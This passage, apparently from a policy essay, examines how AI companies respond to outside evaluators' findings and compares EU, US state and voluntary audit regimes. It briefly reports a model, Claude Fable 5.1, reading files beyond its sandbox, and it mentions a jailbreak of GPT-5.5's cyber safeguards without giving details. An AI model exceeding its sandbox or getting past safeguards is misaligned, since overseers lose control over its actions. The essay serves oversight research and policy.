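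The study's main limit is that it cannot distinguish companies that fixed a problem quietly from those that ignored it. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems with no visible response, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Companies sometimes have good reason to keep quiet, because announcing a fix can show attackers where to look for similar weaknesses. One round of retraining may also address dozens of findings without anyone recording which ones, and companies may not have had time to finish responding to findings from the summer of 2026. The 86% figure is therefore the share of problems with no evidence of a response, and the share that companies ignored could be much lower.

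The missing evidence is still a problem because an evaluator who reports a weakness and hears nothing doesn't know whether to test for it again, warn the public or move on. Customers also can't tell whether the product is safe to use.

Two cases from earlier sections show how demanding the definition of a response is. In 2025, METR's question about pressure on a model's written reasoning led Anthropic to investigate and correct its risk report. That was useful, but correcting a document isn't a mitigation. When an outside partner discovered that Claude Fable 5.1 had read files beyond its sandbox, Anthropic disclosed the incident. Disclosure alone wouldn't count as a response either, because Anthropic would also have to describe what it changed as a result.

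A documented fix may not work, and outsiders can't always check. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a problem that outsiders found in GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI reported that it had addressed the problem, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak of this kind. But the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, so although OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, the public has to rely on the company's own account.

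### Answering every finding

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI needs similar formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. AI evaluators have made some progress on access, but the other four still depend largely on each company's choices.

Among these older bodies, a drug regulator can refuse to approve a medicine, and a nuclear regulator can order a plant to shut down. But a weaker power would be enough to fill the gap in the public record. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can only recommend changes. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, however, the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board sends, and give reasons for rejecting any part of it.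 If AI companies had a similar duty, nobody would have to guess whether a company that said nothing had fixed the problem.

A written reply can still be wrong, so Kalkar and colleagues propose checking it. The company would document what it did about each problem and why, and send this to the evaluator and to a public body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check that the fix hadn't caused related problems. The company and the oversight body would receive the full findings, including confidential details, while a business that uses the model would receive only the findings relevant to its use. In the GPT-5.5 case, this procedure would have required a retest of the final configuration.

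### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside testing of the most powerful models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that external evaluation was Measure 16 in the second draft. The final code, published in July 2025, keeps the requirement with two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early for a qualified independent evaluator and failed to appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

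Companies choose whether to sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, order the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can act on what an outside evaluator finds, though the evaluator has none of these powers.

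American states have taken a lighter approach. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*, roughly the risk that a model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess this risk, but neither law requires an independent audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

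Illinois's SB 315, the audit law mentioned in the last section, is the first of its kind in the United States. The governor signed it in early July 2026, and the yearly audits begin in January 2028. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

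| | Outsider's access | Who publishes the findings | Who can compel a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Enough to test the model properly | The company passes evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office, subject to confidentiality agreements | The European Commission |
| California and New York | Whatever the developer allows | The developer summarises how outsiders were involved | Nobody on the strength of a finding alone, though the state can seek penalties for breaking the law |
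| Illinois, from 2028 | All materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents | The developer, with redactions, within 30 days | The auditor can only recommend changes, but the state can seek penalties |

The Illinois audit covers compliance with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework. It doesn't directly assess whether a model is safe. Suppose that in 2028 a researcher shows a developer that its model gives expert help with making a nerve agent, and the developer does nothing. The auditor should record a breach if the developer committed in its framework to act on such reports within 60 days, but may have nothing to record if the framework doesn't cover outside reports.

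The Illinois authorities may also see less than the auditor, because the developer sends them a redacted copy of the report, whereas Kalkar and colleagues want the oversight body to receive everything. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315 Engrossed*, the text that the state Senate considered before the bill became law, lets a developer redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. This would help readers notice what was missing, but the authorities would still struggle to judge whether a redaction hid something important.

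The penalties are small. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest developer the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. A developer that expected to earn much more by leaving a model unchanged would have little financial reason to comply, although a public finding of non-compliance could also drive away customers.

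Some of the internal reporting channels described earlier cover only breaches of a company's own policy. The Illinois law fills that gap by protecting employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even when their employer has broken no rule. Such an employee could tell the authorities about the nerve agent finding, although the auditor had nothing to record.

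### Promises and proposals

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which, according to the consultancy ML Strategies, directs agencies to create a framework for the secure release of frontier models. Latham & Watkins describe the resulting government review of new models as voluntary. Government testers can learn a lot from the review, but a company can release its model despite their findings.

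In late September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and board scrutiny, and that the White House was considering making the accord binding. For now, companies can decide how much the auditors see and what becomes public, and no auditor can force a change.

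Companies have also proposed stronger arrangements. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. That authority can fine brokers and expel them from the industry because the law makes them join. Without a similar law, an AI company that failed a test could leave the body.

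Anthropic's 2026 Advanced AI Framework says that self-assessment "is not enough" and calls for qualified independent evaluators. Fathom, which campaigns for such evaluators, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the plan includes licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. Pooled funding would address the problem seen in Gujarat, where factories paid their own auditors. Licensing would give whoever issues the licences some control over quality, but evaluators would still need the power to follow up on their findings.

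*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators working inside companies publish detailed reports at least once a quarter, and that companies have no power to block them. An exit clause like the one in METR's pilot with four companies may persuade more developers to take part, but it lets them block reports. Detailed reports take more work than summaries and are more likely to reveal a vulnerability or a trade secret, but they make it easier for readers to judge whether a company's response is adequate. If a company had to answer each quarterly report in the next one, the public would learn about an unfixed problem within months.

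Wider access creates a practical difficulty because the evaluator wants to keep its test prompts private and the developer wants to keep the model private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* treats these needs as one problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google DeepMind and AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, protected the prompts. Google's staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and they expect this to matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. If the evaluator finds a fault, it can retest the repaired model with prompts the developer has never seen.

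### Objections to mandatory audits

Many critics of mandatory audits say that the methods aren't ready. NTIA's *Required Evaluations*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency, quotes industry groups that called outside audits immature and said it was too early to require them. Both the methods and the models have improved since then. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A model that can use tools and work for hours may do much more than such a test would reveal. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment in principle but calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want.

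The objection is much stronger against audits of risk than against audits of compliance. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, restricted access to its unreleased models and reported a serious incident within Illinois's 72-hour limit. But no auditor can yet certify that the risk of a catastrophe is low, for the reasons Cotra gave. A law can therefore require compliance audits now, as long as companies can't present a clean result as proof of safety.

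Qualified auditors are also scarce. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to shrink the pool of eligible auditors considerably at first, because financial auditors may not understand frontier models, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The law gives everyone about 18 months to prepare, and the firm suggests that auditors from nearby fields such as cybersecurity could learn the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting AI auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" to maintain quality. A mandate should attract people to the field by guaranteeing demand, but if demand grows faster than expertise, the first audits may be poor. Under the EU code, however, a company that can't appoint a qualified evaluator may go without one.

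Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. One business group told NTIA that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. An audit of a frontier developer would probably cost more, but even $5 million would be 1% of the revenue of the smallest developer that Illinois covers. Other commenters said that the cost was small compared with the cost of developing the technology, and that smaller companies could have lighter audits.

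The complaint that audits turn into box-ticking is harder to answer. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a developer can satisfy New York's law by using either rigorous evaluators or "cursory tick-box consultants". Because the law penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, it also rewards those that promise little. The same incentive exists in Illinois, where an auditor could give a clean report to a developer with a vague framework and criticise a developer with a more ambitious one for missing a target. An earlier law, passed in New York City in 2021, requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology cites research suggesting that it was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

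Illinois partly answers this by requiring auditors to assess a company's internal controls, including whether the people responsible for safety have real authority, and to recommend improvements. An auditor who did this well could report that an evaluator had too little time or that nobody followed up on outside warnings. But the auditor can't make its recommendations binding. Lawmakers could do more by setting minimum requirements for every framework, such as a deadline for responding to serious findings, so that a company couldn't pass an audit by promising less.

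The last major objection is that companies may capture their evaluators. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by a member of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies, despite claiming to be. It also argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from the companies. A drug maker has to show that its drug is safe before selling it. If an AI company can release a model unless an outsider proves it dangerous, a short or badly designed test benefits the company. The essay favours ending investment in evaluations.

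The Belfer study gives this argument some support, because outsiders had already produced evidence of significant risks and companies rarely answered it in public. But without evaluations, companies would have had no findings to answer and would still have released their models. Independence rules like those in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter reduce the danger of capture, and using several evaluators makes it harder for a company to win them all over. To put the burden of proof back on the company, a law would have to make it show that it had dealt with a serious finding, and let a regulator restrict the model until an independent retest confirmed that the problem was fixed.
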